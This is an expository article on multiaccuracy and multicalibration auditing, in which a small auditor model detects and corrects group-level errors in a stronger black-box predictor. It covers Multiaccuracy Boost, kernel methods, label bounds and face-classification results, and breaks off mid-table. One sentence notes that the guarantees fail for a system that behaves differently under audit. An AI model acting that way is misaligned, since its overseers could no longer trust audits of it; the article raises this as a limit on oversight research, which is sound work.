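# Multiaccuracy auditing: correcting a strong predictor with a small auditor model

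## A strong predictor, a small auditor and a labelled sample

Multiaccuracy auditing finds systematic errors in a predictive model by training a second, much simpler model to detect them. The model being examined, called the predictor, takes an input and returns a probability, for instance that a borrower will repay a loan or that a face in a photograph is a woman's. The simpler model, called the auditor, uses a sample of inputs with known answers to search for a group of inputs on which the predictor's outputs are too high or too low on average. The predictor passes the audit if the auditor finds no such group. If the auditor does find one, the person running the audit can shift the predictor's outputs for that group and search again.

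The method comes from research on algorithmic fairness and has older roots in complexity theory. Its guarantees hold no matter how much stronger the predictor is than the auditor, which makes it interesting well beyond fairness. It is less clear how much passing the audit shows about a predictor. Small auditors have caught large errors in image classifiers. But some theorems imply that ordinary good training already produces a predictor that passes, and others imply that a predictor can pass and still carry almost no usable information about the labels.

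### Queries without retraining

Suppose a company buys image recognition as an online service and suspects that the scores are bad for some of its customers. It can send in pictures and get back scores, but it cannot inspect or change the model. Only the provider can retrain the model, and the provider may have no commercial reason to. The company can still collect a modest number of pictures and label each one correctly. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) presents a method built for this situation. It assumes black-box access, meaning that the company can only query the predictor, and a small labelled sample, called the audit set, from the population the company cares about.

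Kim and colleagues had in mind *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. The two existing benchmarks it examined were mostly made up of lighter-skinned people (79.6% of one, 86.2% of the other), so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, a gap that an overall accuracy figure hides. To find it, Buolamwini and Gebru had to decide in advance which groups to compare and label every face by skin type by hand. Kim and colleagues wanted an algorithm that finds the badly served groups without anyone naming them.

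This is a small, concrete case of a general problem in AI safety, which is how a weaker party can check the work of a stronger one. In Kim and colleagues' face experiment, the predictor was a deep neural network trained on more than 200,000 images, and the auditor was a ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large weights) trained on 855 labelled faces. The auditor only had to learn some pattern in the network's errors, which can be much easier than classifying faces as well as the network does, and it had correct answers to learn from.

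The guarantees cover both models deliberately designed to mistreat one group while looking accurate overall and models accidentally biased by unbalanced training data. But they assume the predictor is a fixed function that stays the same during and after the audit. That is a substantial assumption for a system that might behave differently under audit.

### Errors on average: multiaccuracy

Each input x has a label y, which is 0 or 1. The predictor f outputs a number f(x) between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the label is 1. The residual is f(x) − y, which is positive when the prediction is too high. (Some papers subtract the other way round.) We can learn very little from a single residual. A perfect forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has a residual of −0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it stays dry, and neither is a mistake. Over many such days the residuals average to zero, because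 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. A fault in the predictor therefore shows up as a group of inputs whose average residual stays away from zero.

A test function c picks out such a group. It assigns every input a number between −1 and 1. The simplest kind takes the value 1 inside a group and 0 outside, and fractions allow for partial membership. The auditor class C is the set of tests that the auditor can find or represent, such as all linear functions of the input's features, or all decision trees of depth four. By convention C contains the negation of each of its members. The predictor is multiaccurate for C, with tolerance α, if

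E[c(x) · (f(x) − y)] ≤ α for every c in C,

where E stands for the average over the population. In plain words, no test in the class correlates with the predictor's errors by more than α. Because C contains negations, the condition covers predictions that are too low as well as predictions that are too high.

For a group S, the quantity on the left is the share of the population in S times the mean residual within S, so the protection weakens as groups get smaller. With α = 0.01, the predictor can be off by at most 0.02 on average for a group that makes up half the population, but by as much as 0.2 for a group that makes up 5%. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) instead bounds the mean error within each group, and restricts the definition to groups above some minimum share of the population. The smaller that minimum share,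 the more labelled examples its algorithm needs.

Suppose a predictor outputs 0.5 for everyone, but 70% of people in the first half of the population have label 1 and 30% in the second half do. The overall rate is 50%, so the average residual is zero and a test that covers everyone detects no error. A test that covers only the first half does detect one. Predictions there are too low by 0.2 and the group is half the population, so the correlation has size 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 (negative for the test itself, positive for its negation). The predictor therefore fails at any tolerance below 0.1. A test with the value −1 on the first half and 1 on the second detects the errors in both halves and gives a correlation of 0.2.

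If C contained only the test "everyone" and its negation, this predictor would pass perfectly. The audit therefore depends heavily on the choice of C, and the obvious groups may not be enough. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population split evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women. It accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all black people and half of all white people, but no black women. Checking one attribute at a time would reveal no disparity. The example concerns acceptance rates, but the same arithmetic applies to residuals.

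If C contained every conceivable test, it would include, for any imperfect predictor, the set of exactly those inputs that the predictor got wrong, so only a perfect predictor could pass. Suppose that an auditor, once the outcomes are known, finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have missed a pattern it could have found, or these people may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who raise this problem, hold the predictor to account for every group that someone could have identified efficiently from the data beforehand, and for no others.

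### Errors at each prediction value: calibration and multicalibration

Averaging can also hide errors inside a group. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.9 for half the members of a group, whose true rate is 0.5, and 0.5 for the other half, whose true rate is 0.9. The errors of +0.4 and −0.4 cancel, so multiaccuracy holds exactly for that group. But the predictor ranks the two halves in the wrong order, so anyone who approves applicants with a score above 0.7 will approve the half with the lower true rate.

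To detect this, one has to compare predictions with outcomes one prediction value at a time. A predictor is calibrated if, among the inputs that receive the prediction v, a share v have label 1:

E[y given f(x) = v] = v for every value v that the predictor outputs.

The approximate version allows the two sides to differ by at most α on average over the population. Calibration over the whole population doesn't account for groups. The predictor that outputs 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated because half the population has label 1, but it fails the test "first half".

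Multicalibration is calibration within every group that the auditor class can pick out. Formally,

the average over v of | E[c(x) · (f(x) − y) given f(x) = v] | ≤ α for every c in C,

with each value v weighted by how often the predictor outputs it. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) describes this as multiaccuracy applied to each level set of the predictor, a level set being all the inputs that share one prediction. If C contains only constant functions, the condition reduces to ordinary calibration. In the group with the swapped scores, the mean residual is +0.4 at the prediction 0.9 and −0.4 at the prediction 0.5. The absolute value stops the two from cancelling, and multicalibration fails.

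Between multiaccuracy and multicalibration lies a compromise, which *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) introduced under the name calibrated multiaccuracy: multiaccuracy for the class C, together with calibration over the population as a whole. It would catch the swapped scores if the group were the entire population, because only half of the people with a score of 0.9 would have label 1. A smaller group can slip through. Here is a population in which the group makes up a fifth:

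| Share of population | Belongs to | Prediction | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | the group | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10% | the group | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 40% | everyone else | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 40% | everyone else | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The predictor is calibrated, since exactly 90% of people with a score of 0.9 have label 1, and exactly half of those with a score of 0.5 do. The mean residual is zero both inside and outside the group, so the predictor is also multiaccurate for both. But inside the group, label 1 is more common among people with a score of 0.5 than among those with a score of 0.9, and only the multicalibration test detects this. The group is a fifth of the people at each score, and its mean residual there is 0.4 in size, so the test gives 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 at both scores. The predictor therefore fails at any tolerance below 0.08.

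The main reason to settle for less than multicalibration is the computation and data it requires. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) find multiaccuracy rather weak by itself. They call calibrated multiaccuracy the "Goldilocks zone" because it takes about as much computation as multiaccuracy and recovers much of what multicalibration offers. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of labelled examples needed. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the construction behind one of the upper bounds in a run of about 24 hours.

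The combination can also be understood in terms of whether a fixed set of tests can distinguish real data from invented data. The invented data replace every real label with the flip of a coin weighted by the predictor's own probability. The tests may use the input, the label and the prediction, and the predictor passes if they cannot distinguish the two datasets. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that for one natural set of tests, built from the losses that decision-makers would suffer, passing is equivalent in power to calibrated multiaccuracy. As the table shows, a predictor can pass these tests even if a group's scores are reversed.

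### Auditing as a learning problem

Each of these definitions has to hold for every test in C. With a handful of groups, one can compute each average directly, but the classes of interest are large. Kearns and colleagues count 2ᵈ groups for d protected attributes, which is more than a billion when d is 30. The main obstacle is computation. They note that a sample of the order of d/ε² is enough to estimate all 2ᵈ averages to within ε, but checking a billion groups one by one would be slow, and a class such as all linear functions has infinitely many members.

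We can treat the search for a test that the predictor fails as a prediction task. The predictor fails a test if the test correlates with the residual, f(x) − y. So we label each input in the audit set with its residual and train a learning algorithm on those labels. If the algorithm learns to predict the residual at all, the function it learns is a test that the predictor may fail. This is linear regression when C consists of linear functions, and fitting a tree when C consists of shallow trees.

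For the predictor that outputs 0.5 for everyone, every residual is either −0.5 or 0.5, so no single case looks odd. But a regression of the residuals on membership in the first half would predict about −0.2 for that half and about 0.2 for the other. A sample of 100 labelled people from the first half would be enough to detect this, because the standard error of their mean residual is about 0.046, which puts an average of −0.2 more than four standard errors from zero.

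Learning theory has a name for the ability an auditor needs. An agnostic learner finds a hypothesis nearly as good as the best one in a class, whatever the labels. The word "agnostic" signals that nobody assumes the labels follow a rule from the class, which suits residuals well, since they are mostly noise with perhaps a faint pattern underneath. Let z be a label between −1 and 1, and measure a hypothesis h by its correlation with the labels, E[h(x) · z]. A strong agnostic learner returns an h with

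E[h(x) · z] ≥ (the largest E[c(x) · z] for any c in C) − ε,

for any ε > 0 that the user chooses. A weak agnostic learner promises much less. It comes with two thresholds, ρ and a smaller or equal τ, both above zero. If some c in C has a correlation above ρ with the labels, the learner returns some h with a correlation above τ. If no such c exists, it promises nothing. The hypothesis h need not belong to C.

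Set z = f(x) − y, and a weak agnostic learner becomes an auditor. Whenever some test in C correlates with the errors by more than ρ, the learner returns a function that also correlates with them, and the values of that function indicate where to correct the predictor and in which direction. Suppose instead that its output correlates with the residual by no more than τ, which one can check on fresh labelled data. Then no test in C exceeds ρ, and the predictor is multiaccurate at tolerance ρ. (Learners of this kind succeed only with high probability, so the conclusion holds with high probability too.)

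The connection runs in both directions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that learning a multicalibrated predictor for a class is as hard as weak agnostic learning for that class, up to polynomial factors. Kearns and colleagues proved a matching equivalence for auditing acceptance rates and false-positive rates. Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for very simple classes, such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes or linear thresholds. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, then, no efficient auditor for these classes works on every distribution of data.

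Kearns and colleagues are fairly relaxed about auditing being hard in theory. Their equivalence holds for each distribution separately, so a heuristic like boosting or logistic regression that solves the learning problem on a particular dataset also solves the auditing problem there, and such heuristics routinely succeed on problems that are hard in theory. That seems right for finding errors, but it helps less with interpreting a pass, because a heuristic may find nothing either because the predictor is sound or because the heuristic failed to learn. The formal definition of an audit in Kim and colleagues reflects this difference, since a predictor passes with respect to a particular learning algorithm and a particular sample, which is a weaker statement than multiaccuracy for a whole class.

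### Where the definitions came from

The multiaccuracy condition is older than its name. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that every function g with values between 0 and 1, however complicated, has a simple stand-in h that no test in a given family can tell from it:

| E[c(x) · (g(x) − h(x))] | ≤ ε for every test c in the family.

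The stand-in h is a combination of tests from the family, and its complexity relative to them grows only polynomially in 1/ε. If g is the true rates, h the predictor and the family the auditor class, the theorem's guarantee is multiaccuracy. Trevisan and colleagues wanted a common source for several known theorems in complexity theory, graph theory and additive combinatorics. They noted that h may be wrong on many inputs, but the theorem guarantees that the tests cannot separate the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low.

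Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reached the same condition while studying fairness. They worried that a lender might fit its model mainly to the majority and give every member of a disadvantaged group the same low score. Such a model can be calibrated for the group and still deny loans to the members who would have repaid. They proposed multicalibration as the remedy. They also defined the weaker condition, which they called "multi-AE" (for "accurate in expectation"), and credited the algorithm for achieving it to Trevisan and colleagues. At the same time, Kearns and colleagues independently studied rates of acceptance and false positives across large families of groups.

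The main algorithms in both fairness papers learn a new predictor from labelled data, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also showed that one can enforce multicalibration on an existing model with almost no loss of accuracy. Kim and colleagues focused on that second use. They turned the weaker condition, now called multiaccuracy, into a procedure for people who have to work with a model that somebody else trained.

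## How the auditor finds errors and corrects the predictor

The function h that the auditor returns is also used to correct the predictor. Because h correlates with the residual, subtracting a small multiple of it from the predictor should move the outputs in the right direction, at least on average. The algorithms in this section differ in how large a step they take, which inputs they apply it to, and how often they repeat the process.

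### One correction and its effect on the loss

Suppose the auditor returns a function h with values between −1 and 1 for which

E[h(x) · (f(x) − y)] > α.

The simplest correction replaces f(x) by f(x) − α · h(x). If a new value falls below 0 or above 1, we clip it, meaning that we set it to 0 or 1. To see that this helps, take the squared loss E[(f(x) − y)²] and expand it for the new predictor:

E[(f(x) − α·h(x) − y)²] = E[(f(x) − y)²] − 2α · E[h(x) · (f(x) − y)] + α² · E[h(x)²].

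The first term on the right is the old loss. The second term subtracts more than 2α², because the correlation exceeds α. The third adds at most α², because h(x)² is never more than 1. So the loss falls by more than α². Clipping cannot raise the loss, because the label is 0 or 1 and clipping moves any prediction outside [0, 1] closer to the label.

The squared loss starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, so the auditor can make at most 1/α² corrections, or 400 when α = 0.05. After the last correction, the auditor finds nothing above the tolerance and the predictor passes.

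In the earlier example, the predictor outputs 0.5 for everyone, but the true rates are 70% in the first half of the population and 30% in the second. If h is −1 on the first half and 1 on the second, the correlation is 0.2. One step of size 0.2 corrects both halves, raising the prediction to 0.7 in the first and lowering it to 0.3 in the second. The squared loss falls from 0.25 to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. This drop of 0.04 is the square of the step size, and the remaining 0.21 is noise in the labels that no predictor could remove.

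With a tolerance of 0.05 and steps of the same size, the prediction for the first half would rise to 0.55, then 0.60, then 0.65. The correlation would then be 0.05, which is within the tolerance, so the procedure would stop after three of a possible 400 rounds. The prediction for each half would still be off by 0.05.

The figure of 400 is loose partly because it ignores how good the predictor was at the start. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* applies the same argument to the squared distance between the predictions and the true rates, which is the squared loss without the noise. In the example this distance starts at 0.04, so at most 0.04 / 0.05² = 16 corrections are possible. The limit is lower for a stronger predictor, regardless of its internal complexity. It is 4 for a predictor that is typically within 0.1 of the true rates.

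The step size has to match the correlation that the learning algorithm guarantees. If a weak agnostic learner guarantees a correlation of only 0.01, the step must shrink to 0.01, and the general limit rises to 10,000 rounds. Some learners also accept only the labels −1 and 1, while residuals can lie anywhere in between. The standard solution is to replace each residual with a random label whose average equals the residual. For example, a residual of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.65 and −1 with probability 0.35.

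Ignoring clipping, the corrected predictor is f(x) − α · (h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …), with one h for each round. To use it on a new input, we query the original predictor once, evaluate a few small functions, and subtract α times their sum.

Adding a recalibration step gives calibrated multiaccuracy. When the auditor finds no more errors, the algorithm in *Loss Minimization* sorts the predictions into narrow bins and compares the predictions in each bin with the share of its members that have label 1. If the discrepancies are large, it replaces the predictions in each bin with the observed share and calls the auditor again, because recalibrating may have broken multiaccuracy. The auditor's corrections and the recalibration both bring the predictor closer to the true rates, so the algorithm eventually stops. Let s be the correlation that the weak learner guarantees. The algorithm calls the learner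 on the order of 1/s² times, as for multiaccuracy alone, whereas the best method for full multicalibration known in 2022 needed on the order of 1/(α²s⁴) calls. If α and s are both 0.1, that is 100 calls compared with a million, ignoring constant factors.

### Multiaccuracy Boost, line by line

Kim and colleagues designed their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, for classifiers, where a prediction above 1/2 counts as a guess that the label is 1. It takes the original predictor f₀, a learning algorithm to serve as the auditor, a tolerance α, a step size η, and labelled data in several batches.

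1. Split the inputs into a lower part, where f₀(x) is at most 1/2, and an upper part, where it is above 1/2. This split stays fixed.
2. Take a fresh batch of labelled data and train the auditor on the current residuals three times: on all inputs, on the lower part only and on the upper part only.
3. Of the three resulting functions, keep the one with the largest average of h(x) · (f(x) − y).
4. If that average is at most α, stop and return the current predictor.
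5. Otherwise, multiply the odds f(x) / (1 − f(x)) by e^(−η·h(x)) for every input in the part that h came from, and return to step 2.

The split separates wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. The two may have different causes, and a simple auditor has a better chance of learning each pattern alone. The split also catches some errors that would cancel in a plain multiaccuracy audit. In the earlier table, for example, a fifth of the population had their scores of 0.9 and 0.5 swapped, and the errors cancelled. Within the upper part, the test "in the group" covers only the people with a prediction of 0.9. They make up 10% of the population and have a mean residual of 0.4, so the correlation is 0.04 and the predictor fails at any tolerance below that. In effect, the algorithm checks calibration within groups using only two bins, so it would still miss a swap between 0.6 and 0.9.

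Fresh batches matter because each audit depends on the results of earlier ones. If we audited the same 500 people ten times and corrected the predictor each time, we would increasingly fit chance patterns in those 500 labels. The predictor would eventually pass the audit on those people without having improved for anyone else. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that labelled data are often too scarce for separate batches, and suggest pooling the data and adding random noise to the measurements to limit overfitting. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had already developed this approach for multicalibration with tools from differential privacy, which studies how to compute statistics without revealing much about any one record. If every group in the class makes up at least a share γ of the population, the noise reduces the number of labels needed from the order of 1/(α⁶γ⁶) to 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5).

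*Multigroup Robustness* (2024) presents a variant that audits on the entire dataset in every round, because its guarantee requires multiaccuracy on that dataset. A fresh sample is safer when the audit's results need to hold for new inputs. Step 3 of the pseudocode measures the correlation of h on the same batch that trained h, which inflates the result. With a small batch, it would be better to measure the correlation on held-out data.

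Choosing the largest of the three correlations means each round improves the predictor more, and updating only the part that h came from leaves the other predictions unchanged. The update multiplies odds, whereas the simple version subtracted from probabilities. With η = 0.2 and h(x) = −1, a prediction of 0.5 rises to 0.55, but a prediction of 0.99 rises only to 0.992. The result always stays between 0 and 1, so the algorithm needs no clipping. However, the update can't correct outputs of exactly 0 or 1, because their odds are zero or infinite and multiplying them changes nothing. Someone who used the algorithm on an overconfident or hostile model would first have to move such outputs slightly inwards, for instance to 0.001 and 0.999.

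Because of the stopping rule in step 4, the procedure audits the predictor as well as correcting it. The algorithm returns a version of the predictor only after the auditor has checked that version and found no correlation above α.

### How many rounds and how many labels

For the convergence proof, Kim and colleagues switch from squared loss to cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual label. It suits the multiplicative update, because the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logarithm of the odds is exactly the residual, f(x) − y. One update lowers the average cross-entropy by at least

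η · E[h(x) · (f(x) − y)] − η² · E[h(x)²].

The proof allows for errors of up to α/4 in measuring correlations, and the algorithm updates the predictor only when the measured value is at least 3α/4, so the true correlation is at least α/2. With η = α/4, each round lowers the loss by at least α²/8 − α²/16 = α²/16. Since cross-entropy cannot go below zero, the number of rounds is at most 16/α² times the starting loss. This is the first half of Theorem 2. The bound holds for any auditor that keeps finding correlations, even if it cannot reliably search a whole class.

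Like the bound for squared loss, this one is smaller when the initial predictor has a lower loss, and it is loose in practice. For an initial cross-entropy of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.05, it allows up to 1,280 rounds, but the face experiments, which used a faster variant, stopped after five and seven rounds.

The second half of Theorem 2 bounds the number of labels needed and, unlike the first half, requires the auditor to be an agnostic learner for a class C. Each batch must be large enough to measure every test in C to within about α at once. This takes on the order of d/α² examples, where d is a measure of the size of the class, such as the logarithm of the number of tests in it. Over all the rounds, the total grows as 1/α⁴. For a class of a million tests, d is about 14, and the example above would require some 5,500 labels per round and 7 million in all, ignoring constant factors. The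 bound is therefore of little use for judging an audit with 855 labelled faces. Kim and colleagues did not try to optimise it, and much of the total comes from drawing a new batch for every round.

Later work has found how many labels these guarantees require. Except for the bound of Kim and colleagues, the rates in the table come from *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026). These rates hold up to logarithmic factors, for families of tests that are not too large.

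| Guarantee | Labels grow as | Effect of halving the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy, bound of Kim and colleagues | 1/α⁴ | 16 times as many |
| Multiaccuracy, best possible | 1/α² | 4 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised predictor | 1/α^(5/2) | 5.7 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic predictor | 1/α^(8/3) | 6.3 times |
| Multicalibration | 1/α³ | 8 times |

A randomised predictor may give different answers to the same input, and allowing this surprisingly reduces the number of labels needed, although it doesn't change the rate for multicalibration. The original multicalibration algorithm of 2017, converted to the same measure of error, needed on the order of 1/α⁷ labels. The newer algorithms build a predictor from the labels rather than starting from an existing one, so the table shows what is possible in principle, not how many labels are needed to correct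 a particular model.

Kim and colleagues also describe a faster variant, in which the auditor fits the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the prediction instead of the residual. This derivative is 1 / (1 − f(x) − y). For an input with label 0, it is 2 when the prediction is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, so confident mistakes dominate the fit. Their Proposition 4 states that the number of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Making the tolerance α ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed number of rounds, whereas the bound in Theorem 2 grows a hundredfold.

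This speed depends on how well the auditor can learn the derivative. In the formal version, the auditor returns zero and the algorithm stops as soon as either the loss is small or the best available fit to the derivative is poor. Proposition 4 therefore limits how long the algorithm runs but doesn't guarantee that the final predictor is good. Stops caused by a poor fit should be common when labels are noisy, because the derivative depends on the label, which a function of the input alone cannot predict accurately. In the face experiments, Kim and colleagues used this variant with ridge regression and smoothed the derivative wherever its size exceeded 10, to keep a few extreme cases from dominating the fit.

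### What the correction guarantees for a group

So far the guarantees concern averages over the population. Someone who is already well served by the predictor may reasonably ask whether a correction meant for others will make their own predictions worse. The "do-no-harm" guarantee, Theorem 3 of Kim and colleagues, addresses this. Let S be a group that makes up at least a share γ of the population, and suppose the auditor tests membership in S and its negation. If α is at most β · γ, then

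error of the corrected predictor on S ≤ 3 × (error of the original on S) + 4β,

where the error is the share of S that the predictor puts on the wrong side of 1/2.

An example shows where the factor of 3 comes from. Suppose the original predictor gave more than 1/2 to everyone in the upper part of S, and 2% of them have label 0. The corrected predictor has passed the audit on the upper part, so its average prediction for these people nearly matches their average label. If it has pushed some people with label 1 below 1/2, each of those predictions is too low by at least 1/2. Only predictions that are too high for the 2% with label 0 can offset this, by at most 1 each. The new mistakes can therefore amount to at most 4%, plus whatever the tolerance allows. The original 2% may still be wrong too, which brings the total to 6% plus the same allowance. The argument depends on auditing the upper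 and lower parts separately, which is the main theoretical reason for the split.

The bound is weaker than its name suggests. For a group that makes up 20% of the population and a tolerance of 0.01, β has to be at least 0.05. If the original error on the group was 2%, the theorem allows it to rise to 3 × 2% + 20% = 26%. Bringing the second term down to 2% would require a tolerance of 0.001, which would make the limit on the number of rounds a hundred times higher. Errors can also rise in practice. In one of the face datasets used by Kim and colleagues, the error for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. They call the bound very pessimistic and expect no increase at all, since every update lowers the loss on the part it changes. That expectation is too optimistic, because the average loss can fall while the number of mistakes in some group rises. The theorem also covers only groups that the auditor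 tests.

A related result, Proposition 1, turns multiaccuracy into a guarantee of accuracy. Consider an ideal test for the group S that is −1 where the label is 1, 1 where the label is 0, and 0 outside the group. Multiplied by the residual, it gives the absolute error |f(x) − y| for every member of S, so nothing can cancel. Nobody has this test, because it amounts to the answer key. But the auditor class may contain a function c that comes close to it. Let τ be the average of |c(x) − ideal test| over the population (this τ has nothing to do with the threshold of a weak learner). If the predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance α, the average absolute error contributed by S is at most α + τ. Each misclassified input contributes at least 1/2, so

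error of f on S ≤ 2(α + τ)/γ.

With α = 0.01, τ = 0.02 and a group that makes up 20% of the population, the bound is 2 × 0.03 / 0.2 = 30%.

Suppose c is either −1 or 1 inside the group and 0 outside. Each member that c gets wrong then adds 2 to the gap, so τ = 0.02 means that c is wrong about 1% of the population, or 5% of the group. The auditor class therefore contains a simple rule that classifies the group with 95% accuracy, but the bound guarantees only 70% accuracy for the audited predictor. Even with a tolerance of zero, the bound on the predictor's error would be 20%, four times the error rate of c. If accuracy on this group were the only aim, it would be better to find c and use it.

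So the proposition confirms that richer auditor classes give stronger guarantees, but it is of little use when the predictor solves a task that no simple function can solve, which is the case that makes auditing interesting. In that case τ is large and the bound is vacuous. The original guarantee about average errors still holds, and every correction still lowers the loss. For multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a guarantee about accuracy that doesn't depend on any simple rule being accurate. Correcting an existing model raises its squared distance from the true rates by less than 6α, and a correction that changes the predictions a lot reduces that distance.

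### How this differs from ordinary boosting

A round of Multiaccuracy Boost is very nearly a round of gradient boosting. Gradient boosting builds a predictor from many small models, usually shallow trees, by fitting each new one to the gradient of the loss and adding it to the sum. The residual is such a gradient, up to a factor of 2 for squared loss and with respect to the log-odds for cross-entropy.

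Ordinary boosting typically starts from a constant and must build all its accuracy from small models, which takes plenty of data and a class of models whose combinations can express the answer. Multiaccuracy Boost instead starts from a predictor that someone else has already trained, often on far more data than the audit set contains. With so few labels, the auditor must use simple classes of functions to avoid fitting noise. A sum of a few simple functions would be a poor substitute for the original model, but it can be enough to correct it. If the audit set comes from a different population than the training data, the same loop adapts the model to the new population, and Kim and colleagues suggest it as a lightweight alternative to more elaborate adaptation methods.

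Ordinary boosting usually stops after a set number of rounds or when the loss on held-out data stops improving. Neither rule checks whether the remaining errors follow a pattern that a small model could find. Multiaccuracy Boost stops when its auditor finds no such pattern. Kim and colleagues describe this as a certificate, but it holds only for the auditor and data that produced it. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) still treats it as a question to settle whether a rule that halts after finitely many steps guarantees multicalibration, a stronger condition, and how the number of steps should depend on sample size.

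### Correcting everything in one step

If the auditor could find the worst test exactly, and we knew which multiple of it to use, we might not need the loop. *Kernel Multiaccuracy* (Long, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind called KMAcc, which regresses the predictor's errors on the inputs once and subtracts the result.

The method relies on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice, the RBF kernel, equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Every kernel comes with a class of functions, roughly those that one can build by adding up similarities to various inputs, and the auditor class consists of the members of this class up to a certain size. It can be far richer than linear functions or shallow trees. Yet the test most correlated with the errors has an explicit formula. Up to a constant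 factor, it is

h(x) = the average over the audit set of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · k(x, xᵢ).

The auditor estimates the predictor's error on a new input by multiplying each labelled input's residual by its similarity to the new input, then averaging the results. Suppose the audit set has three inputs. Two resemble the new input, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 and residuals of −0.6 and −0.4. The third has a similarity of only 0.01 and a residual of 0.8. The auditor's estimate, h, is then (−0.54 − 0.20 + 0.008) / 3, or about −0.24. The predictor was too low on the two similar inputs, so it is probably too low on the new one.

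The corrected prediction is f(x) − λ · h(x), clipped to between 0 and 1. To choose the multiplier λ, Long and colleagues try a grid of values on separate labelled data and take the smallest one that brings the correlation within the tolerance, so that the predictions change no more than necessary. They divide their data into four parts: one to train the original model, one to compute h and tune the kernel width, one to choose λ, and one to test the result. The method avoids repeated rounds but still uses two separate labelled samples for the correction.

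The predictor's errors on n inputs form a vector in n-dimensional space, and the tests form a subspace. Subtracting the vector's projection onto that subspace leaves a remainder perpendicular to every test, so one step brings the correlation with each test to exactly zero. An ordinary least-squares regression of the residuals on a set of features does this for all linear functions of those features, on the sample used for the fit and before clipping. The kernel formula, however, is a similarity-weighted average, which in general is not the projection. Long and colleagues derive a condition under which the two agree. They say the linear kernel satisfies it, but under their formula this also requires features that are uncorrelated and on a common scale. The condition does not hold in general for the RBF kernel, which they use in their experiments, so the evidence that one step suffices there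 is empirical.

*Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient* (2025) proves a weaker result, that a single round of ridge regression on the residuals always lowers the multiaccuracy error on the sample. The method subtracts the fitted function directly, like the simple correction at the start of this section. How far the error falls depends on the data, so anyone who needs it below a given tolerance has to check it and repeat the round if necessary.

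The empirical evidence for KMAcc is fairly good. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, where a logistic regression classified 85% of the points correctly, the values of h correlated at 0.83 with the errors on new points. Long and colleagues then tested KMAcc on four prediction tasks from US census data, each in two states, with four types of original model. In most cases the correction brought the error on the test set below the chosen tolerance of 0.01, and the models' ability to rank people stayed about the same or improved. KMAcc had the lowest multiaccuracy error overall when compared with LSBoost, which is designed for multicalibration, and MCBoost, a software version of Multiaccuracy Boost that measures each correlation on separate validation data.

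Long and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours KMAcc, because they measured the error with the same kernel class that KMAcc corrects for, while the other two methods search different classes. Most of the original models had a noticeable multiaccuracy error before correction, but the neural networks had almost none.

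## The view that small auditors find the errors that matter

When Long and colleagues audited neural networks, there was almost nothing to correct. Auditing has worked much better in other experiments, which support a more optimistic view. Training minimizes a model's average loss, which rises only a little when the model does badly on a group that supplies few of the training examples. The resulting mistakes share a cause, so they often share a feature, such as dark skin in a photograph. A simple function can pick out that feature even when the task itself requires a deep network. Because the auditor only has to learn this one pattern, a few hundred labelled examples may be enough.

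Kim and colleagues accept that an auditor will miss mistakes that are too complicated for it. They argue from their experiments that the groups on which a classifier errs are easy to identify in many realistic settings. The mistakes that stay hidden would then be scattered and put no recognisable group at a disadvantage. Tolerating such mistakes is sensible when the goal is fairness, but less so for a system in which one rare mistake could be a disaster.

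### Faces

The clearest example comes from experiments on face classification in 2018. Kim and colleagues trained a deep network to classify faces as male or female on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and it reached 98.4% accuracy on test images. They then audited it on LFW+a, whose demographic make-up resembles CelebA's, and on PPB, the photographs of parliamentarians from *Gender Shades*. They used 855 of the PPB photographs for the audit and 415 for testing.

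The auditor was a ridge regression on features from an autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to compress and reconstruct images. Kim and colleagues did not give it anyone's race or skin colour. They provided the gender of each audited face only as the label, not as an input.

The original network misclassified 9.9% of the PPB test faces, or about 41 people. About 35 of them were dark-skinned women, who made up only 21% of the test set. After five rounds of correction, the error rate for dark-skinned women had fallen from 39.8% to 12.5%, or about 11 women.

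| Test set and group | Share | Original error | After auditing | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPB, everyone | 100% | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
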